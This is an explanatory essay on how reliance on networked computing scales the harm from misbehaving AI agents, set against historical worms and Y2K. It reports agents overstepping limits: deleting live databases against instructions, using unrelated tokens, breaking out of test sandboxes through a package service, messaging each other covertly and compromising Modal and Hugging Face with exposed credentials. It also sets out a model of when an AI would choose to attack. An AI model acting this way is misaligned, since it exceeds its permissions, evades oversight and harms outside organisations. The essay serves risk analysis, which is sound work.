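# How dependence on networked computing infrastructure shapes the scale of harm from misbehaving AI systems

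## What determines how much damage a misbehaving AI can do

Banks, hospitals, shops and power companies do much of their daily work on computers, most of which depend on other computers elsewhere. Some of the software on these computers now consists of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a command line, a browser or other programs. An agent can write and run code, log in to services and change live data, and sometimes it does these things wrongly. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR described the following month. The damage from a wrong action depends partly on the action itself and partly on how many machines, firms and people rely on the system it affects.

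### Misbehaviour and misuse

A misbehaving AI is an AI system that takes harmful actions its developers and operators did not intend. The simplest cause is error. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. They distinguish such mistakes from misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover biases that training left in the model as well as scheming.

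In practice, it is hard to tell whether an agent made a mistake or pursued a goal nobody gave it. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on all changes to live systems. The agent had explicit instructions to change nothing, so it is hard to blame the deletion on ignorance, but also hard to call it a plan. The distinction affects the size of the loss mainly through what happens afterward. An agent that made a mistake does no further harm once someone stops it, while one that pursues a goal nobody gave it may do the same thing again or interfere with the repair.

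The extreme case is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, reserves the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Other definitions are looser. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the term when a human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that this wording, read literally, would cover a deleted database. It instead grades events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). On that scale,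 a deletion like Replit's is a "deviation", with limited damage and easy containment. The strict definition is more useful for judging scale, because a term that covers both a lost database and human extinction doesn't indicate how large the harm is.

Misuse differs from misbehavior in that a person directs the AI system to do harm and it complies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this requires no divergence from the user's intention, so a system that follows instructions perfectly offers no protection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise separates misuse from misalignment by who or what bears the main responsibility. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies them by the use that led to the harm, regardless of whether the system worked. Under this rule, misuse excludes harm from an error in ordinary use but includes harm that someone deliberately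 caused with a system that worked exactly as its makers built it to.

Hijacked agents are hard to classify. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user's wishes. The user sees misbehaviour, but a person chose the harm, so the rule in *Whose Risks Count?* treats an attacker who acts through a system as a misuser. Misuse and misalignment can also combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

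A valid delete command has the same effect on the computer that receives it whether it comes from a thief, a tired engineer or an AI agent, so ordinary outages and human cyberattacks are usable evidence of how far damage spreads. They are much weaker evidence of how often an AI agent would start doing damage, which systems it would hit, or whether it would stop.

### What an agent can act on

A server is a computer that stores data or runs programs for other computers, and a network links computers so they can exchange data. Many organisations rent their servers from a cloud provider, a company that supplies computing, storage and software over the internet to many customers at once. Mell and Grance's *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, written for the US standards institute, describes a "shared pool" of resources that customers can take up and release "with minimal management effort".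 This affects how much damage a misbehaving AI can do, because many customers depend on the same pool and giving up a server or a disk takes as little effort as renting one.

A credential is a password, key or token that gives a person or program access to a system. A control system is a set of computers that operate physical equipment such as power switches, pumps and valves. A firm can restore lost database records from a backup, but if a control system burns out a transmission line, the repair requires new hardware.

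An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, shows how these factors combine. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes do no harm. When it ran into a problem with a credential, it took a token from an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleting a block of storage. That storage held the live database, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

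PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, its founder, Jer Crane, complained that nothing in Railway's process had warned him that the token could also delete live data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, largely supports his complaint. Abdelwahab concedes that the token had the broadest of four levels of access and that the process for creating tokens did not make the narrower choices obvious.

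Stix and colleagues distinguish an agent's affordances, the means its surroundings offer for affecting the world, from its permissions, the authorisations it holds. At PocketOS, the agent's affordances were a command line and a readable file containing a token. Its permissions covered everything in the company's account, although its task concerned only a test environment. An AI model that can only produce text for a person to review has neither. Agents can do damage before any human has a chance to intervene, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates their failures as potentially more harmful.

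### A rough formula for the harm

To a first approximation, the harm from one wrong action is:

harm ≈ systems reached × loss per system per hour × hours until restoration + losses among those who depend on the affected systems

The number of systems that a single failure or action can affect is its reach.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database, and the firm that owns it loses $1,000 an hour for the ten hours it takes to restore. The harm is 1 × $1,000 × 10, or $10,000. Now suppose the agent works at a provider that runs such databases for 5,000 firms, and the same error deletes all of them. If each firm loses $1,000 an hour for ten hours, the harm is 5,000 × $1,000 × 10, or $50 million. Neither figure includes losses to the firms' own customers, which belong in the last term.

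A loss of $50 million is still well short of a national emergency. Stix and colleagues use a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack against data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. At $10,000 per firm, an outage would have to affect 140,000 firms to reach that level. If it affected only 5,000 firms, it would have to last 280 hours, or nearly twelve days.

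The multiplication is crude, mainly because the factors depend on one another. If 5,000 databases vanish at once, the provider's engineers may have to restore them in turn, so that the last firm waits far longer than ten hours. Or the provider may have a recent copy of everything and restore all 5,000 in one hour, which would reduce the total loss to $5 million. The hourly loss also depends on how many firms are offline, since a car rental firm's customers can go to a competitor only if the competitor is still operating. It can also grow as the outage continues, because a business that can improvise for an hour may be unable to do so for a week.

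Even so, keeping the factors separate is useful, and existing work often doesn't do it. Stix and colleagues plotted twelve loss-of-control scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, but few of those scenarios described persistence in detail, so they used a single cost estimate for both axes. Such a graph cannot distinguish a widespread but brief disaster from a narrow but long-lasting one, and the two need different remedies.

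### How dependence acts on each factor

Networks extend an AI system's reach in several ways. One is through credentials that grant more access than a task needs, as at PocketOS, where a token for one chore covered a whole account. Another is through copying. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observed in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) that an AI system on one computer could copy itself to any number of others it has access to. Worms, which are much simpler programs, also copy themselves from computer to computer without anyone's help. The important quantity for a worm is its doubling time, which is how long the number of infected machines takes to double. If that is one hour, one infected machine becomes 1,024 in ten hours.

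A failure can also reach many systems without spreading between them. In a common-mode failure, many systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or model, as with the hypothetical provider with 5,000 customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same risk for agents that run on one underlying model or use the same tools, and adds that errors can pass between agents that work together. It reports only limited evidence of such failures in deployed systems.

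The loss per hour depends on how much work an organisation does through the missing system and whether it has kept another way to do that work. Some rental firms that used PocketOS could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars. The potential harm is far greater in critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, communications, payments, transport and hospitals.

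Dependence on networked infrastructure can lengthen or shorten recovery, and the PocketOS incident shows both effects. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours. PocketOS had kept its recent backups with Railway, which also hosted the data, and they appeared to have been deleted too. The newest copy the company could find was three months old, according to heise online, so Crane's staff began to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and email, which had survived on other companies' servers. Railway then recovered the database. It keeps disaster backups at a separate site, and by Abdelwahab's account the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The title of the OECD entry therefore overstates the permanent loss.

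Restoration is harder still if people rely on the AI system that must be switched off. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, Bengio lists obstacles to unplugging an AI system, including the ease of copying software and the likelihood that people who depend on the system's services will resist. The second obstacle can arise even if the system is not cunning.

The last term of the formula, the losses of those who depend on the affected systems, grows through cascades, which are chains of failures where each failure causes the next through a dependency. The cascade at PocketOS was short. A deleted database stopped the software company's service, so rental firms lost their bookings and travellers waited at the counter.

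### Two opposed claims

One view is that connections between systems turn small faults into large ones. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that critical failures of advanced AI models could widely disrupt essential services and infrastructure networks, and could amplify existing weaknesses elsewhere. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices share a pattern in which complex systems outpaced their operators' ability to intervene, despite extensive testing.

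The opposite view is that engineers build large networks to absorb faults, and mostly succeed. Shah and colleagues argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and that it should work about as well against the mistakes of AI systems. They use "severe harm" to mean harm to humanity as a whole, so a ruinous week for 5,000 firms would not qualify. They also limit the argument to mistakes, where there is no adversary, so it does not apply to a misaligned system that works around the safeguards.

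The PocketOS incident partly supports both sides. Railway's dashboard already delayed every such deletion for 48 hours so that a customer could undo it. But the agent sent its command through the programming interface, the channel that other software uses, where deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. The damage an agent can do therefore depends heavily on whether safeguards cover the routes it uses, and Railway had put many of its safeguards in the dashboard that people use.

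Both claims can also be true, because the average loss can fall while the worst loss grows. If each of the 5,000 firms runs its own server and has one $10,000 failure every ten years, there are 500 failures a year, costing $5 million in total. If they all move to a provider that fails only once in a hundred years, the average cost drops to $500,000 a year. But the tail loss, meaning the loss in the rare worst cases, rises from $10,000 to $50 million, because one failure now affects every firm.

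## How today's dependence compares with earlier periods

Thousands of firms have come to share one provider only recently, and most of the connections through which a fault can spread are also recent. Comparing the same fault at different dates shows how much these changes matter. One such fault would be a programming mistake that makes a program copy itself to every computer it can enter and keep each one too busy to do useful work. A very similar program spread beyond its author's control in November 1988, so part of the comparison is documented. The harm from such a mistake depends on how many machines are connected, what routes run between them, which essential functions rely on them, and whether people can do the work some other way.

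### The 1960s

In the 1960s, a misbehaving program would probably have stopped only one computer. Large organisations ran payrolls, accounts and some cheque processing on mainframes, most of which were not connected to other computers and received their work on punched cards and tape. Manufacturers' designs were often incompatible, so a program written for one company's machine would usually not run on another's. Arpanet, the US Defense Department network from which the internet grew, began in 1969 and connected four computers by the end of that year.

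The US air defence system and American Airlines' booking system, Sabre, were exceptions. Both linked their computers by telephone line, and Sabre served more than a thousand terminals around the country. A runaway program in Sabre could have stopped American from selling seats, but it could not have reached another airline, and many of the staff had kept bookings on paper cards only a few years before.

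Large failures also happened before infrastructure depended on networked computers. In November 1965, a wrongly set protective relay at a power station in Ontario set off a blackout that cut electricity to about 30 million people, some of them for 13 hours. The power grid was already a network, but a stray computer program could not have reached it.

### The Morris worm of 1988

By 1988 the internet was useful almost entirely to researchers. It grew from about 200 host computers in 1982 to 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 by early 1989, with perhaps half a million users, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Users sent email, moved files and borrowed time on supercomputers.

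On the evening of November 2, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto this network. It had four ways into a machine. Two were flaws in common utility programs, one for delivering mail and one for looking up other users. The third was guessing passwords, which was easy. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* says some sites reported that simple word lists quickly broke over half of their passwords. The fourth was trusted hosts, a feature that let users allow certain other computers in without a password. The worm didn't need a flaw to use this access, because people had already granted it.

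Morris did not intend the overload. He programmed the worm to check whether a machine already had a copy, but to install another copy one time in seven regardless of the result, so that administrators couldn't keep it out by making machines falsely report that they had one. He underestimated how often the copies would run this check. Copies accumulated until some machines could do no other work and some failed completely.

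The usual estimate that the worm infected 6,000 machines, or 10% of the internet, rests on weak evidence. GAO traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which somebody then extended to the whole network. But the worm could run only on Sun-3 and VAX machines, and sites differed in how many of those they had. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the total between 1,000 and 3,000 machines, or roughly 2% to 5% of the internet.

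The worm stopped research computing. It reached most of the major US research centres, including Berkeley, NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. It did not affect classified or operational military systems, and it destroyed no files. People at most sites had removed it by Friday evening, two days after its release. The Harvard researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million, mostly in staff time.

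The repair effort relied on the same network the worm had spread through. Programmers at Berkeley had a first set of countermeasures ready by 5 a.m. on Thursday, less than twelve hours after the worm appeared, but many sites did not receive the instructions because they had disconnected to protect themselves. Some administrators used telephone and fax instead.

The worm resembles misbehaving AI in two ways. It did something its author had not planned, on a scale he had not intended, and some of its access was legitimate. Its limited damage is a weaker guide to the harm misbehaving AI could do. Experts told GAO that a slightly altered worm could have erased files, or changed them unnoticed for weeks. Even that version would have hit a network that no hospital or power station relied on from hour to hour.

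### ILOVEYOU and the worms of 1998 to 2005

The internet had about 72 million hosts at the start of 2000 and around 400 million users. Offices relied on email, and a very large share of them used the same Microsoft software, so a program that worked on one office computer would usually work on another.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) finds that between 1998 and 2005 lone hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. The best known is ILOVEYOU, which spread from the Philippines in May 2000 as an email attachment disguised as a love letter. When someone opened it, it overwrote files on the computer and emailed itself to everyone in the address book. Strictly speaking, it was not a worm, since it needed a person to open it, but millions of people did. The Pentagon and the British Parliament shut down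 email systems to get rid of it. Its author, a student named Onel de Guzman, admitted two decades later that he had wanted to steal passwords for internet access.

Later worms spread without anyone clicking on anything, and they began to disrupt services that people depend on. In January 2003, Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, less than 0.05% of the internet's hosts and a far smaller share than Morris's worm reached, even by the Harvard estimate. But it put about 13,000 Bank of America cash machines out of service and forced emergency dispatchers near Seattle to take calls on paper. The following year Sasser, written by a German teenager, cut British coastguard stations off from their electronic maps, and they also went back to paper.

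The share of machines a program infects is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. Slammer caused more harm beyond the computers themselves than its predecessor because banks and emergency services had since connected to the network, often without planning for what else could reach them through it. It would have done more if dispatchers had not still had paper forms and known how to use them.

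### The year-2000 problem

In the middle of this period, the same society faced a different fault, which didn't have to spread because it was already in the programs. To save memory, programmers had for decades stored years as two digits, so on January 1, 2000 a computer might read "00" as 1900. It was a common-mode failure with a known date. Nobody knew where all the affected programs were, so organisations had to list their systems, ask their suppliers about theirs, and work out what would stop if each one failed. For many it was the first such inventory, and together these inventories amounted to a worldwide audit of dependence on computers. The consultancy Gartner estimated the cost of the whole effort at $300 billion to $600 billion.

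Very little failed when the date changed to 2000. A US intelligence agency lost some satellite data for a few days. Errors that go unnoticed can do more harm than obvious failures. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages for months and gave about 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their baby's risk of Down's syndrome.

People have argued ever since about why. Those who did the work say it succeeded because they found real faults in banking, telephone and power company software and fixed them in time. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin reply that countries and small businesses that prepared late or hardly at all came through about as well, and that it would have been cheaper to fix most systems after they broke. Defenders of the work answer that the late starters often relied less on computers, and that many used software which foreign suppliers had already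 corrected. Both sides have a point, and there is no proper control group to settle the question. The evidence does seem to rule out the worst forecasts for unprepared countries, which weakens the idea that a widespread software fault automatically leads to social collapse.

The year-2000 date problem is a weaker precedent for a misbehaving AI than it might seem, because it came with years of notice and did not react to attempts to fix it. The inventories made for it are a more useful precedent. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* proposed that a national strategy against computer attacks draw on the year-2000 experience.

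### Dependence in 2026

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that about 6 billion people, roughly three-quarters of humanity, used the internet in 2025. Cloud computing hardly existed as a business in 2000. By 2023, 45% of EU businesses with at least ten employees paid for it, up from under a fifth in 2014, according to Eurostat. US consumers also use less cash, which fell from 31% of their payments in 2016 to 14% in 2024, according to Federal Reserve surveys. The World Bank found that about two-thirds of adults worldwide made or received a digital payment in 2021.

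These figures measure use, which isn't quite the same as dependence. A shop that takes cards may also take cash, and a business that rents cloud storage may keep nothing essential there. Measuring dependence would require knowing how well people manage with the alternatives when the usual system fails, and nobody collects statistics on that. There is reason to think the alternatives have weakened. For example, a hospital that moved to electronic records fifteen years ago now employs many nurses who have never worked from paper charts.

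AI is beginning to add to this dependence. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, raises the related concern that removing manual controls could make systems less resilient during an attack.

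Morris's program would not work in 2026, because the flaws it used were fixed long ago. It would be much harder for a modern equivalent to break in, but one that did would reach machines that handle wages, prescriptions and deliveries.

| Period | Machines connected | Essential functions relying on them | Routes between them | Manual alternatives | Likely harm from the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
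| 1960s | Very few; four on Arpanet at the end of 1969 | Payroll, some cheque processing, air defence, some airline bookings | Tapes and cards carried by hand; a few telephone lines | Paper files, and clerks who still used them | One organisation loses its computer for hours or days |
| 1988 | About 60,000 on the internet | Research; almost no essential services | Research networks, shared logins | Telephone, fax, waiting | Two days of lost research time |
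| Around 2000 | About 72 million | Office work, email, some banking and emergency dispatch | Email, the web, links into office networks | Cash, paper and telephone, still in regular use | Days of lost office work; short interruptions to some services |
| 2026 | Billions | Payments, hospitals, transport, communications, parts of power supply | Cloud services, automatic updates, stored credentials, AI agents | Uneven, and less practised | Little if defences hold; otherwise essential services in many countries |

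### What the early warnings got right

A committee of the US National Research Council noticed this trend early and published *Computers at Risk* in 1991. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Fears 'Major Computer Disaster'*, the panel wrote that the country had been "remarkably lucky" so far, but that there was reason to think its luck would soon run out. The panel judged that no existing body could meet the need for better computer security and called for a new Information Security Foundation, funded by members' subscriptions and fees for evaluating products.

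The National Research Council returned to the subject after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002). In *Announcing a new CSTB report on cybersecurity*, Lin (2002) conceded that "not much has changed" in security as people practised it, and that security had on balance become worse relative to the threat. *Computers at Risk* had been among the first reports to suggest that networking would let problems travel between computers and multiply the number of possible attackers, and the National Academies' *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007) concluded that this had happened.

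The next major warning, about essential services, came from a commission that President Clinton set up in 1996, as Federal Times' *The wake up call* (2016) recounts. After fifteen months, the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection delivered *Critical Foundations* (1997), which attributed rising vulnerability to growing dependence on information and communications systems. The commission wrote that the right command to a power station's control computer could do as much damage as a backpack full of explosives, and that a routine disturbance could grow into a regional outage. However, it said it had found no evidence of an impending attack that could cripple the country.

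A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, the NSTAC, reached a similar view of the electricity grid. Its *Electric Power Risk Assessment* found no case in which an electronic intrusion had cut off power, and judged that an intrusion was extremely unlikely to cause a nationwide outage unless it was part of a major coordinated attack. It expected regional risk to grow as utilities replaced proprietary control systems with standard ones, relied more on outside contractors and connections, and gave others access to information about their transmission lines, as new federal rules required.

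The commission had more practical effect than the 1991 panel. It asked for clearing houses where companies in each sector could share information about threats, and for a policy office in the White House. A presidential directive followed in 1998, and several industries soon set up clearing houses.

These reports correctly forecast intrusions and regional power cuts but overestimated the scale of the harm. Ukraine had regional power cuts in 2015, but the predicted national disaster did not happen. In *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack*, Sulmeyer argues that cyber operations have rarely had the broad and lasting effects that theorists, journalists and US officials long expected. He attributes this partly to attackers struggling to predict what their operations will do and to assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. These obstacles are only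 partly reassuring about AI, because capable AI could relieve the shortage of experts, and a system acting in error can cause harm without predicting the effects of its actions.

### Whether dependence lowers the bar for a dangerous AI

Writers on AI risk have used the same history to argue about how capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe. Many older scenarios assumed that it would need to be superintelligent, far better than people at nearly everything. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that it would need only enough skill in one crucial area, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people. He calls an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society a "major strategic advantage", and defines a catastrophe as ten million or more deaths.

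How much skill an AI needs to pose a major risk depends on the world as well as the AI. Sotala gives a biological example, in which the offensive ability that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are. In the full chapter, which he published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), he also applies the idea to computers, noting that surveys had found large numbers of industrial control systems connected to the internet with no protection. He doesn't quite say that dependence lowers the level of skill needed, but it follows fairly directly, because a given level of skill does more damage if more of what keeps people alive runs through systems that an AI can reach.

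As a made-up example, suppose a disaster means $10 billion in losses. If each computer that stops costs $100, because clerks take over with paper, an AI system must stop 100 million computers to cause a disaster. If each one costs $10,000, because there are no clerks and no paper, it needs to stop only one million. But if better security means that only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the AI must attack 100 million computers to stop that million.

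For an AI that acts deliberately, there is also the question of whether it would want to. Sotala borrows a simple model from Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. If P is the chance that an attack succeeds, a rational AI attacks when:

P × value of success + (1 − P) × value of failure > value of continued cooperation

If an AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed attack at 0 and cooperation at 60, it attacks once its chance of success is above 60%. Brittle infrastructure raises that chance for an AI of any given skill, so weaker systems have reason to try.

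But AI also depends on people, as Sotala points out. An AI needs electricity and hardware, and for now people supply both, so an attack that wrecks the economy also wrecks the AI's own supplies. If that cuts the value of a successful attack from 100 to 50, and cooperation is worth 60, the AI does better to cooperate even when the attack is certain to work. This protection weakens as automation spreads, because the AI then needs fewer human workers. It also doesn't prevent errors, because a program that overloads machines by mistake does so without calculating the effect on its own power supply.

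The argument's main weakness is the very large gap between the known harm from cyberattacks and ten million deaths. When Sotala wrote the chapter, he knew of no cyberattack that had directly contributed to a death, though he listed several that had damaged equipment or disrupted emergency services. Greater dependence plausibly narrows the gap, but nobody has measured by how much, and the threshold for harm on that scale could still be high. Biological weapons, whose harm doesn't pass through a computer, can kill that many people far more easily.

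In the popular press, Gizmodo's 2013 article *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* made a bolder case. It predicted that infrastructure would be "brittle as glass" in a few decades, and that by the 2040s an AI with narrow skills and no common sense could knock out a power grid or set off an economic collapse. It argued that infrastructure in 2013 was not yet integrated enough for anything really terrible to happen. If Pendleton and colleagues are right about the grid, integration has since advanced at least as fast as the article expected. There is less evidence of brittleness. Even the article's main example, the "flash crash" of May 2010, was followed by a quick partial recovery. Automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 1,000 points within minutes, but the index regained some 600 of them in the next twenty minutes.

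### Better security since 2005

The teenagers who wrote worms in 2004 would find it much harder to spread them today. That year Microsoft began shipping Windows with its firewall switched on, and automatic updates, mail filters and protections against common memory errors became widespread over the following years. Repairs are also faster. GAO found that more than a month after the Morris worm of 1988, several vendors had still not supplied patches for the flaws it exploited, and one company had to prepare about twelve versions of every fix. A large software company can now patch hundreds of millions of machines within days. The update channel is itself a shared dependency, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed in July 2024, but it usually reduces the number of machines a worm can enter.

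Halstead and Righetti write that the bottleneck for a worm's author today is an "elite exploit", a method of attack that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive remote control, and requires nobody to click on anything. Lone hackers can rarely develop one. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two great worms of 2017, used exploits that the US National Security Agency had built and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. States have carried out the major attacks of recent years. So fewer people were able to cause damage even as the possible damage per machine rose.

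AI may undo some of this. In 2025, Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median expert said 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative, because AI models became much better at developing exploits in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Their study is about people misusing AI, but a misbehaving AI with the same skill would not need a hacker to direct it. However, CSET expects AI to take over defensive work that currently overwhelms people. If it does so reliably, defenders could gain more from AI than attackers.

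The improvements since 2005 also do little to stop a program that has been given access. Firewalls and patches keep out unauthorized programs, but an AI agent usually has credentials from its operator. Morris's worm had similar access in 1988, when trusted hosts let it in without a password. The older protection, being able to carry on without the computer, therefore still matters. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a paper on autonomous military hacking systems that escape control, recommends that governments pay for analogue backups in critical infrastructure. These would restore some of the ability to work without computers that the dispatchers near Seattle had in 2003.

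## How an AI agent's actions cross from one organisation to another

An AI agent that holds its operator's credentials can do a lot of harm inside the operator's own systems, but it needs a connection to another organisation to harm anyone else. Such connections are common because ordinary work requires them. Organisations download each other's software, hold keys to each other's services, accept messages from the public and rent computers that are open to the internet.

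### How organisations are connected

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from a shared repository. A change to a popular package reaches everyone who installs the next version. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a package for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, and the agent then published a blog post shaming him. Its owner had not instructed it to do anything of the kind. The harm fell on one person, and the rejected code may have been good. But the agent needed only Shambaugh's approval to get its code onto a very large number of computers.

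A supply-chain attack inserts harmful code into software that others will install. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Stored credentials also connect organisations. A company's server often holds keys to its cloud provider, its code store and its messaging service, because programs need those keys to run unattended. Whoever controls the server can use all of them. At PocketOS, one token in a readable file let an agent delete data held by another company. People also publish keys by accident, for example in code or data they share, and anyone who finds one can use it until its owner cancels it.

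Public web services often need no key. A contact form or a tip line accepts whatever a visitor sends, and its owner usually can't tell whether the visitor is a person or a program. A customer can also leave a rented cloud computer open to the internet. An intruder can then run programs on it and use it to reach other targets, even if the cloud provider's own systems are secure.

Human attackers have used all these routes for years. AI agents differ in that their operators connect them to many of these services on purpose.

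### What agents are connected to

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as one that reads a calendar or sends an email. All of the tools use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other programs. Stein used an AI model to sort them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen human experts checked samples and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

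The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Over the 16 months of the study, tools that take actions rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

General-purpose tools also rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Unlike a tool built for one service, a general-purpose tool, such as one that controls a web browser, works with almost anything, which makes it hard to list what an agent can reach. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can get a user's Google Drive files through a tool made for that purpose, through a browser if it has the password, or by running code if it has a token. If an operator removes the dedicated tool, ChatGPT may still be able to reach the files.

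Software work accounts for 67% of these tools and 90% of the downloads, and it is where agents are most likely to come across shared repositories and stored credentials. The number of published servers (small programs that each offer a set of tools) with a tool for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein found only a few tools for other high-stakes work, such as managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones. Medical tools tended to process images rather than prescribe anything.

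Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they count installations rather than actions, and many may come from developers who are only experimenting. Stein could also match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures. The study leaves out private tools, so it may miss the most sensitive connections. In a survey Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents limited their autonomy, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. An agent can still do serious damage within that limit, as the one at PocketOS did when it deleted the database with one command.

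Stein argues that an agent's underlying model determines how prone it is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether the misbehaviour does damage. An agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user but can't act on anything itself. Stein's argument depends on agents having only the tools their operators meant to give them, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI acquired many more.

### The path from OpenAI to Hugging Face

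The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The research model did most of what followed. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to have no internet access.

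Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a hard task, the more likely they were to try methods that OpenAI had not intended.

The sandboxes had one opening, through which agents could fetch the software packages they needed from OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores packages from public repositories. Many agents shared this service and found that they could use it to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

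The package service could also reach the internet, because it had to download packages. From July 8, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes this as a permitted dependency becoming a path to the internet. JFrog has since fixed the weakness, and Willison (2026) counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes. JFrog also sells the service, Artifactory, to other companies, so some of them presumably had the same weakness without knowing it.

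The agents then found a base outside OpenAI. A customer of the cloud company Modal had put an application online without requiring a password, and on July 9 agents took control of the customer's sandbox, though they did not break into Modal itself. They also stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, using a credential that somebody had exposed online.

Agents in several test runs had meanwhile inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to the test. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. On July 11, agents uploaded datasets that exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face automatically processes uploads. The first datasets exposed some of the company's own credentials, and later ones let the agents run commands on its production systems, the computers that serve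 its customers.

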